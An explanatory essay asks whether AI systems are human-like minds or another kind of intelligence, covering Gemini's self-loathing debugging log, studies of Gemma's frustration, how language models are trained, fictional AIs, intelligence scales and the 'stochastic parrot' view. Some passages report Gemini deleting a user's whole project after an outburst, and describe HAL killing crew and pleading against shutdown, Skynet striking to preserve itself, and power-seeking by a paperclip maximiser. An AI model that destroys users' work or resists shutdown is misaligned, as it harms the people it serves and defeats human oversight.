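# Are AI Systems Human-like Minds or a Different Kind of Intelligence?

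## What the question asks, and how a language model is made

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to think of it as a human-like mind or as some other kind of intelligence. Most of the systems in dispute, including the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. These systems hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, and they learned much of this from text people wrote. Yet they had no childhood, and most have no body. The question is partly philosophical, but it is also practical, because anyone who has to predict or control an AI system relies on some idea of what it is.

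### One failure and four explanations

In July 2025 a programmer left Gemini, Google's language model, to debug a half-finished compiler. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log the programmer found on returning. After its first attempt at a fix, Gemini wrote that it was hopeful. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error. It made more than twenty further attempts, writing along the way that it was "a broken man" and was going to have a stroke, and ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, attributed this to a looping bug. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that when users asked Gemini about it, it answered that it has no feelings and that the fault was a bug.

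The behaviour is easy to reproduce. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a series of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. A separate model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In the longest version, with seven rejections, over 70% of conversations with Google's freely downloadable model Gemma 27B scored 5 or higher. The average score rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. Under 1% of conversations with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families scored 5 or higher.

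On the smarter-human picture, machine intelligence is a greater amount of human intelligence, with human motives included. Someone who holds this view would read the debugging log as showing that Gemini wanted to fix the program, could not, and became discouraged. On the pattern-finding view, AI systems extract statistical regularities from human data and are not minds or agents. PC Gamer gives this kind of explanation, that a model trained on an internet full of despairing programmers may well write despairingly when the code won't run.

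The human-character view is that an assistant behaves like a human-like character, simulated by a network that is itself quite unlike a human. *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) presents one version. On this view, Gemini's network would have been writing the part of a desperate programmer, or possibly of a robot. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reports a theory that Gemini picked up its gloom from fictional droids such as Marvin the Paranoid Android. Lastly, the alien-mind view is that AI systems are intelligent but differ from humans in origin, abilities, inner workings and possibly goals. Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, took a position close to this in *An Alien Mind*. On this view, the words are human because the training text was, and whatever kept the system going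 for another twenty rounds may have no human counterpart.

It matters which explanation is right, since Soligo and colleagues cite cases of Gemini deleting a user's entire project after such an outburst. But the obvious tests don't distinguish between the explanations. When the researchers added reassuring words to the prompts (puzzles are sometimes tricky, and proving that one has no solution is also a win), Gemma's average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2. A discouraged person, a simulated character and a text predictor given calmer input would all respond this way. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from the behaviour whether it comes from coherent internal states, role play or patterns in the training data.

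### Five ways of being like a human

The question is hard to answer partly because "like a human" can mean several things. A system might resemble people in the process that produced it, its abilities, the inner process behind those abilities, or its goals. It might also have experience, so that failing at a task feels like something to it. Likeness in one respect is at best weak evidence of likeness in another.

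In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they make a useful distinction between two ways it can be familiar. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Both are matters of degree. In their view, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, tests outward familiarity in speech but not the mechanisms that produce it.

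Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers, programs that label pictures, to show that a system can give the same answers as people but reach them differently. Classifiers agree with people about a huge range of photographs, yet a change too slight for any person to see can make a classifier label a photograph as something else entirely. In 2019, experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features that are present in the images but invisible to people. This difference didn't show in how they labeled ordinary photographs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the experiments in reply to the many critics who took the mislabeling as proof that the programs had learned nothing real.

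Living things can also resemble humans in some ways and differ in others. An octopus shares an origin and some broad goals with people, because it is an evolved animal that has to find food and mates, but its nervous system has a very different architecture. A language model is nearly the reverse case, since it discusses grief or tax law in fluent English but has never had to find food.

Experience is the hardest of the five to assess from outside. Gemini wrote despairing messages in the log but denied having any feelings when users asked. Both responses came from the same training, so both are weak evidence of whether it felt anything. We can still ask what Gemini will do next without settling that question.

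### Learning to predict text

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Programmers feed the network examples instead of writing in rules of grammar or arithmetic, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the resemblance to biological neurons as loose. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called "attention" gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. People invented the transformer and the learning algorithm, but neither is a copy of how people think or learn.

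*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a toy example of what the network practises on, using the 15 puzzle, a tray of sliding tiles that the player puts in order. Bhatia made up a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved. Each sentence opens with 16 symbols that describe a scrambled board, and each later symbol names the next tile to slide, until the full stop. A network that guesses the next symbol is therefore guessing the next move. Bhatia suggests that if it can do this consistently for any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle.

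Real language models do the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so confident mistakes get large penalties. The algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

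Pretraining is this exercise on an enormous scale. Developers collect and filter text from across the internet, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process it for weeks or months. The content is overwhelmingly human, but there is far more of it than any person learns from. Someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words.

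A model has to learn a good deal to predict text well. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some grasp of the steps of long multiplication. In another of their examples, a character asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

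### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and have the network generate the Assistant's lines. It is easy to confuse the network, which produces the text, with the Assistant, the character whose replies the network has learned to produce.

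Post-training then shapes those replies. Developers train the network on example dialogues and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In the original method for assistants, the scores reflect human raters' preferences. Much of this work aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values its makers or users want it to have. Human influence on the process has become less direct. Developers now train many models on text that other models generated, and the graders, as Pachocki notes, are usually AI systems that apply a written statement of how the model should behave.

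Gemma's frustration gives some idea of what each phase contributes. Soligo and colleagues had base models and their finished versions continue the same half-written replies. The base models of Gemma and two other families, Qwen and OLMo, expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Post-training lowered the rate in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. From a neutral opening, finished Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for finished Qwen and OLMo. The researchers had no access to Google's training records, so they cannot say which part of the training was responsible. The trait looks like temperament, yet it was quite easy to remove, at least in this model. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies, favouring the calm ones, cut Gemma's rate of strongly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

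### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A program can check a model's work on mathematics problems and code without a human rater, by comparing the result with the known answer or running the software to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning on such tasks is a large part of how recent models became strong. It depends on people in a different way from pretraining, because people choose the tasks and decide what counts as success but need not show the model how to succeed. The algorithm strengthens any method that scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

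This choice of tasks affects what the models are good at. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, argues that models have improved most where a machine can check the answer, and less in fields such as writing or consulting, which have no clear measure of success. As a result, models outperform people on some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the company Opper asked 53 models in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

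Training of this kind also encourages a model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered with a sugar cube. A model with a chain of thought went through the lines one by one, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud because the model learned its language from human writing, but this doesn't show that the model reached its answer the way the words suggest.

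### Working as an agent

An AI agent is a model run in a loop by software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, and feeds the results of each action back to it as new text. The user sets the goal, and the model plans and chooses the steps with much less supervision than a chatbot gets.

Gemini was working in this way on the compiler, which may explain why things got so bad. Every failed test, and every gloomy remark about it, became part of the text the model had to continue. Soligo and colleagues deliberately tried something similar, cutting off extremely frustrated replies shortly before the end and having models continue them. Even with the calming training, Gemma stayed strongly frustrated in 38% of its continuations, and no model recovered consistently. This is roughly what one would expect of a text predictor, though people who are that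 upset don't usually recover in the middle of a sentence either.

### What the strongest systems can do

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* places it among hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. Agents inside OpenAI complete research tasks that take them four to eight hours, although Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks needed a human to step in at least once. It is uncertain how far such ability extends, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest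 problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

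## The smarter human of science fiction and the single scale of intelligence

The picture of AI as a smarter human combines two ideas, that intelligence is a single quantity and that a machine with enough of it will want what people want. Fiction has spread both for over a century. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but might still struggle to plan a wedding doesn't fit easily into this picture. The two ideas are also independent, and some theorists who treat intelligence as a quantity reject the idea that machines will have human motives.

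### What fictional machines want

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood. A scientist named Dr. Gall has given one robot, Radius, a better brain than the rest. Radius smashes some statues, refuses to work and announces that he wants to be "master over people". To find out what is wrong, Gall sticks a needle into Radius's hand and tells him that he is about to be ground to powder. Radius's pupils react, his heart flutters and he sweats with fear, and Gall starts to doubt that he is a robot. So in the play a better brain comes with pride, fear and resentment of the boss. When the robots revolt, their manifesto calls people parasites and orders every robot to kill them. Unlike most human strikers, the robots also insist that "Work must not be stopped".

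Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which the creation turns on its maker, and he gave his robots three laws in order of priority. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. These are roughly the priorities of an ideal servant. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that most of the stories in *I, Robot* involve behaviour that the laws alone don't predict. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws a storytelling device and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report refers to them. In Asimov's later story *The Bicentennial Man*, a robot named Andrew wants people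 to accept him as human. He wins his freedom in court, replaces his metal parts with organs and finally arranges to die, because people won't accept an immortal as one of them.

The computer HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), starts with a motive less like a human desire. According to *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), it has to make the mission succeed, keep the crew safe and, above all, keep the mission's objectives secret from the crew. These duties conflict once two astronauts grow suspicious. HAL kills one and refuses to let the other back into the ship. A machine with badly chosen instructions and no feelings might do the same, but HAL also pleads while the survivor disconnects it, and says it is afraid.

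Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war because it sees humanity as a threat to its existence. It strikes first, as a frightened general might. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model recall decisions that machines make in 824 works, most of them fiction. The model wrongly recalled that Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, which is a nobler motive but just as human.

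In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer. She wants to love and be loved, and she worries about having no body. Near the end she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Soon she leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere he can't follow. She is still motivated by love, but on a scale no human could manage.

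The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about minds whose motives people can't follow. The title character of *Golem XIV* is a supercomputer that the US military builds to help it win wars. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it stops cooperating because it considers war and violence illogical. Unlike Radius, who also refused to work, Golem has no wish to rule anyone. It lectures visiting scholars on evolution and the limits of human reason, and eventually stops speaking for reasons nobody establishes.

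The mind in Lem's *Solaris* is an ocean that covers a planet, rather than a machine. Generations of scientists have studied it without learning what, if anything, it wants. The ocean fills their research station with living copies of people from their memories, including the main character's dead wife. The scientists can't tell whether the copies are gifts, experiments or a side effect of something else, and they keep guessing at human motives because those are the only ones they know.

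### What studies of AI stories have found

Larger surveys suggest that fictional AI is usually closer to Radius than to Golem. Osawa and colleagues worked with experts from an association of Japanese science fiction writers to choose 115 fictional AIs, rate them on traits such as language, learning and human shape, and group them by similarity. The largest group, with 46 of the 115, was human-like characters. HAL fell into a group of helpers, mostly vehicles and equipment, and Skynet into a group of networks that run a society's infrastructure. Yet the average consciousness rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for the helpers and 0.81 for the networks, close to the 0.85 for the human-like group. Writers seem more willing to imagine an AI without a human body than one without a human mind. The experts chose the AIs for variety, and nearly all the works are Japanese or American, so these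 proportions can't be generalized to fiction as a whole.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and covers mainly the English-speaking West. It gives three reasons why so many fictional machines have a human shape. People regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they take them as the model for any intelligent being. They also imagine machines doing jobs that people do. Finally, films need actors and dramas that an audience can follow. These reasons would lead writers to give machines human shapes and motives whatever real machines turned out to be like, so the popularity of this picture is poor evidence that it is true.

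The data blog Stat Significant, in *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 plot summaries and estimated that roughly half of on-screen AIs are villains, a share that has changed little in seventy years. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, grouped the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the text they could classify, was full of words like "gun", "shoot" and "run" and came mainly from the Terminator films. The next, with 22%, came mainly from Star Wars, where robots fight alongside people. These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more.

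A friendly machine can fit the smarter-human picture just as well as a hostile one. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) summarises Nadine Hammele's study of Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s. Hammele counted 29 films in which an AI threatens society or individuals, and 21 in which an AI has to escape from people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. Another 13 were love stories in which the relationship eventually fails, as it does in *Her*. An AI's longing for freedom is as human a motive as a desire to conquer. The threats in the films changed over the decades from physical strength to cunning and manipulation.

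Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
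| Power over others | The machines turning against us |

In their account, control separates each hope from its fear. An analysis of a database of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society workshops, similarly found that control, or the loss of it, came up repeatedly in films about AI. But only the last fear in the table requires a machine with motives of its own. A machine with no desires could still make people redundant, or make them need one another less.

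It is harder to say how much these stories affect what people believe. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named *The Terminator* most often as an influence on the public, followed by HAL, but this is their impression, not a measurement. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, says people tend to picture a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul". She adds that real systems have no malevolence or human intent. That is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing, including these stories.

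### The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence

Theorists have also predicted that machines will have what people have, and more. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

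Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the ranking of AI systems that grew out of this idea. Narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, is at the bottom. Deep Blue ranks below people despite beating them at chess because it can do nothing else. Next comes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often define as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He described a machine matching one human, then all of humanity combined, and then far exceeding both.

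People ranked animals in this way long before they ranked machines. In *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, the historian of science Amanda Rees argues that the animals commonly thought most intelligent are those that look and behave most like us. Tests of animal intelligence also favour sight over smell or touch, because hand-eye coordination mattered so much in human evolution. No animal can outrank humans when humans are the standard, but a machine might, and Rees thinks this may be why people find AI frightening.

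Placing machines on a single scale of intelligence doesn't require giving them human motives. One of Bostrom's own examples is a paperclip-making machine that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. It has none of Radius's pride or Skynet's fear. Some argue that it would still seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

One good reason to want a single scale of intelligence is that human abilities are correlated. People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on puzzles about shapes, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that standard intelligence tests, correctly applied, all measure roughly the same thing. The scores stay stable over a person's life and predict academic performance well. If machines were like this, you could learn most of what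 you needed to know about them from a few tests.

A scale also makes forecasting possible. Plotting machine intelligence over time requires a number for the vertical axis. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, saying that intelligence is growing exponentially makes no sense unless you can order different intelligences along a line.

But the usual human scale is unsuitable for machines. An IQ score compares one person with a larger group, and Legg and Hutter argue that this kind of comparison doesn't work for machines because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Some intelligence tests also include memory and arithmetic tasks, which are trivial for a computer. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think this shows that the models have human-level general intelligence, because the correlation between IQ puzzles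 and other abilities comes from studies of humans.

### A definition that doesn't mention humans

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence so that the same measure would apply to a person, a fly or a chatbot. Informally, they take it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and acts.
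- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. This is where goals come in, since the environment determines what earns a reward.
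- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits a weight of about one in a million.
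- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the sum of its weighted rewards over all environments.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already test whether people prefer simple explanations, and the weights reward agents for the same preference.

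Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and repeats the best one 90% of the time, would score higher because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The formula doesn't restrict how an agent works internally or what its goals are, so it treats intelligence as a quantity, separate from human motives.

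However, no program can compute $K$ exactly, so researchers can only approximate the measure. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter show that changing the language alters complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable language. But each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

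### Whether one number can rank different minds

Legg and Hutter call the problem of how to weight performance in different areas fundamental. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any solution requires an arbitrary choice. To get a single score, someone has to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number, and nothing about intelligence itself determines which to use.

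Suppose a machine and a person take three tests, each scored out of 100, in proving theorems, planning a wedding and emptying a dishwasher. How they compare overall can depend heavily on the weight given to each test.

| Invented scores | Theorems | Wedding | Dishwasher | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| Person | 40 | 90 | 95 | 50.5 | 75 |

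The machine is well ahead if theorems get most of the weight, but the person is well ahead if all three tasks count equally. If the other two tasks have equal weight, the machine and the person tie when theorems make up about 57% of the total. A mathematics department could reasonably give theorems more weight than that, and a catering company could reasonably give them less.

The weights would hardly matter if all three scores reflected one underlying ability, as they do to some extent in people. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is one real thing even in humans. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it is not clear that this belongs to the same capacity as solving word puzzles. Leaving out vision would omit a large part of what human minds do. And whatever makes human abilities correlate, such as a shared brain design or years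 of school, may not have the same effect in a machine.

The list of tasks raises the same difficulty as the weights. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is anthropocentric to leave such things off the list, because doing so makes human intelligence the standard for everyone. They ask why the standard isn't apes, which presumably also have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People have also revised the list as machines improved, as they did with chess, which counted as a pinnacle of human intellect until a computer won at it.

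This argument is strong against precise rankings but weaker against rough ones. If the invented machine scored 99, 98 and 97, it would beat the person on every task and come out ahead whatever the weights. Even if its dishwasher score were only 90, below the person's 95, the person would win overall only if the dishwasher task made up more than about 62% of the total weight. When one system is better at nearly everything, most reasonable scales will rank it higher. That is why we can say a person is more intelligent than a fly without first choosing a formula. The same reasoning helps when comparing similar systems, since a new language model tends to beat the one it replaces on most tasks.

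This suggests that the idea of superintelligence is easier to defend than the idea of human-level intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires better performance than people in virtually every domain, so it doesn't depend on how different abilities are weighted. "Human-level" does need weights, because without them a system that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others has no clear place on the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would still object that superintelligence in this sense is unlikely, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture.

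Good's argument could still apply to a machine with uneven abilities. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, even if it is worse at other tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a related warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. If people expect AI to behave just like a human before it becomes superintelligent, they may be caught off guard, because AI might never go through a humanlike stage.

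## The view that AI finds statistical patterns and has no mind

Proponents of the pattern-finding view reject ranking AI systems against people because they think AI systems aren't minds. They attribute any thinking in the output to the people who wrote the training data. The view explains some odd failures very well but is less successful at explaining the systems of 2026.

### Parrots, markets and card catalogues

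The best-known phrase for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper described a language model as a system that joins pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. It argued that readers find meaning in the result because people understand language by imagining what a speaker intends, even when there is no speaker. Bender had already argued, with a thought experiment about an octopus tapping an undersea cable, that text alone can't teach meaning. The 2021 paper mainly warned about consequences, such as models repeating the prejudices in web text and people trusting fluent writing that no one takes responsibility for.

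*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the view a more positive form. It classes large models with writing and print, which let people use what others know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that knowledge. A market price, for example, summarises information about supply, so a buyer doesn't need to know about a strike at a distant mine. But such summaries always leave something out. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks tracked the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building. The authors see a language model as the same kind of summary, made from an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

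On this account, a chatbot seems like an agent because people struggle to think about large systems in any other way. They also talk about markets and states as if these had intentions. Real agents, such as humans and other animals, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could do all this one day, since brains do. But they think large models are a different kind of thing and will remain so however big they get. They write that language models are no more agents than library card catalogues were. Shalizi (2025) is blunter than his co-authors. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he denies that the models have beliefs or goals, or that they reason or plan.

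Farrell and Shalizi take the argument further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They argue that every creature and institution has to work with a simplified picture of its surroundings. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Language models simplify text, and they call it a "category error" to treat these models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also make the testable claim that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations in exchange for better results in common ones.

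### Predicting text by counting

The simplest program that predicts text just counts pairs of words. Suppose its whole training text, or corpus, is three sentences:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat chased the mouse.
- The mouse ate the cheese.

The word "the" appears six times. "Cat" follows it twice, "mouse" twice, and "dog" and "cheese" once each, so the program gives "cat" a probability of 2/6, or one third, after "the". It does the same for every other word, and it treats the end of a sentence as one more thing that can come next. "Chased" follows "cat" once and the end of a sentence follows it once, so each has a probability of one half.

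To write a sentence, the program picks one word after another according to these probabilities until it picks an ending. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Leaving out the steps that are certain, the probability of "The dog chased the cat" is 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/36. "The mouse ate the cat" appears nowhere in the corpus, but its probability is also 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/36. The program can produce new, grammatical sentences without any information about what mice eat. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear AI called a "parrot".

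It also gives a probability of zero to sensible sentences such as "The dog ate the cheese", because "dog" never comes before "ate" in the corpus. Counting longer sequences would prevent some of the nonsense but make this problem much worse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, or about 10⁹⁴. A corpus of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ of them. Most possible sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible sequences, ten million times as many as the corpus could hold. Most long passages are therefore missing from the corpus, and a table of counts is no help with them.

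So a model has to generalise by treating different contexts as alike. The three words for animals in the corpus are used similarly, so a better program could pool their counts. Together they appear five times and are followed by "ate" once, so pooling gives "ate" a probability of 1/5 after "dog" and raises the probability of "The dog ate the cheese" from zero to 1/180. Shalizi calls this smoothing and says it is how language models produce sensible replies to prompts that never appeared in their training text. In his account, the attention mechanism determines which contexts count as similar and how similar they are.

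That seems right, but "smoothing" covers tasks of different difficulty. It is easy to pool examples about dogs with examples about mice, but finding the right similarity for a multiplication problem that nobody has written down before is hard to distinguish from knowing how to multiply.

### The marks that prediction leaves

If a language model is a text predictor that people use for other tasks, its training to predict text should affect how well it does them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it). They chose mostly tasks that a simple procedure can solve, where the probability of the text shouldn't matter, and predicted that it would matter anyway. They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in web text than on rare tasks that are no harder, and better when the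 correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected likely input to help somewhat too.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. You would expect anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 to be able to undo a shift of 2.

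GPT-4's results on other tasks were similar:

| Common task or likely answer | Accuracy | Rare task or unlikely answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | Use an invented variant with a different ending | 13% |
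| Decode a shift of 13 when the answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | The same when the answer is scrambled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words to get an ordinary sentence | 97% | The same when the result is scrambled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it to get an ordinary sentence | 83% | The same when the result is scrambled words | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues checked two objections. The first is that letter puzzles might be unfair to language models, which process tokens rather than letters, but GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. The second is that sorting in reverse order might simply be harder, but GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, while mentions of alphabetical order are roughly 150 times as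 common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order.

They explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. A model has to find the most probable output given the input, and:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

In a cipher task, the first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter, but models are rarely perfect. In one test, the correct answer was that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 answered "changed", which differs by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chanted" fits the code with a probability of 0.9 and "changed" with only 0.05, but that "changed" is 100 times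 as likely in that sentence. Then the wrong word scores 5 and the right one 0.9. When GPT-4 could hardly decode a message at all, the second factor determined the answer. GPT-4 decoded one message about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

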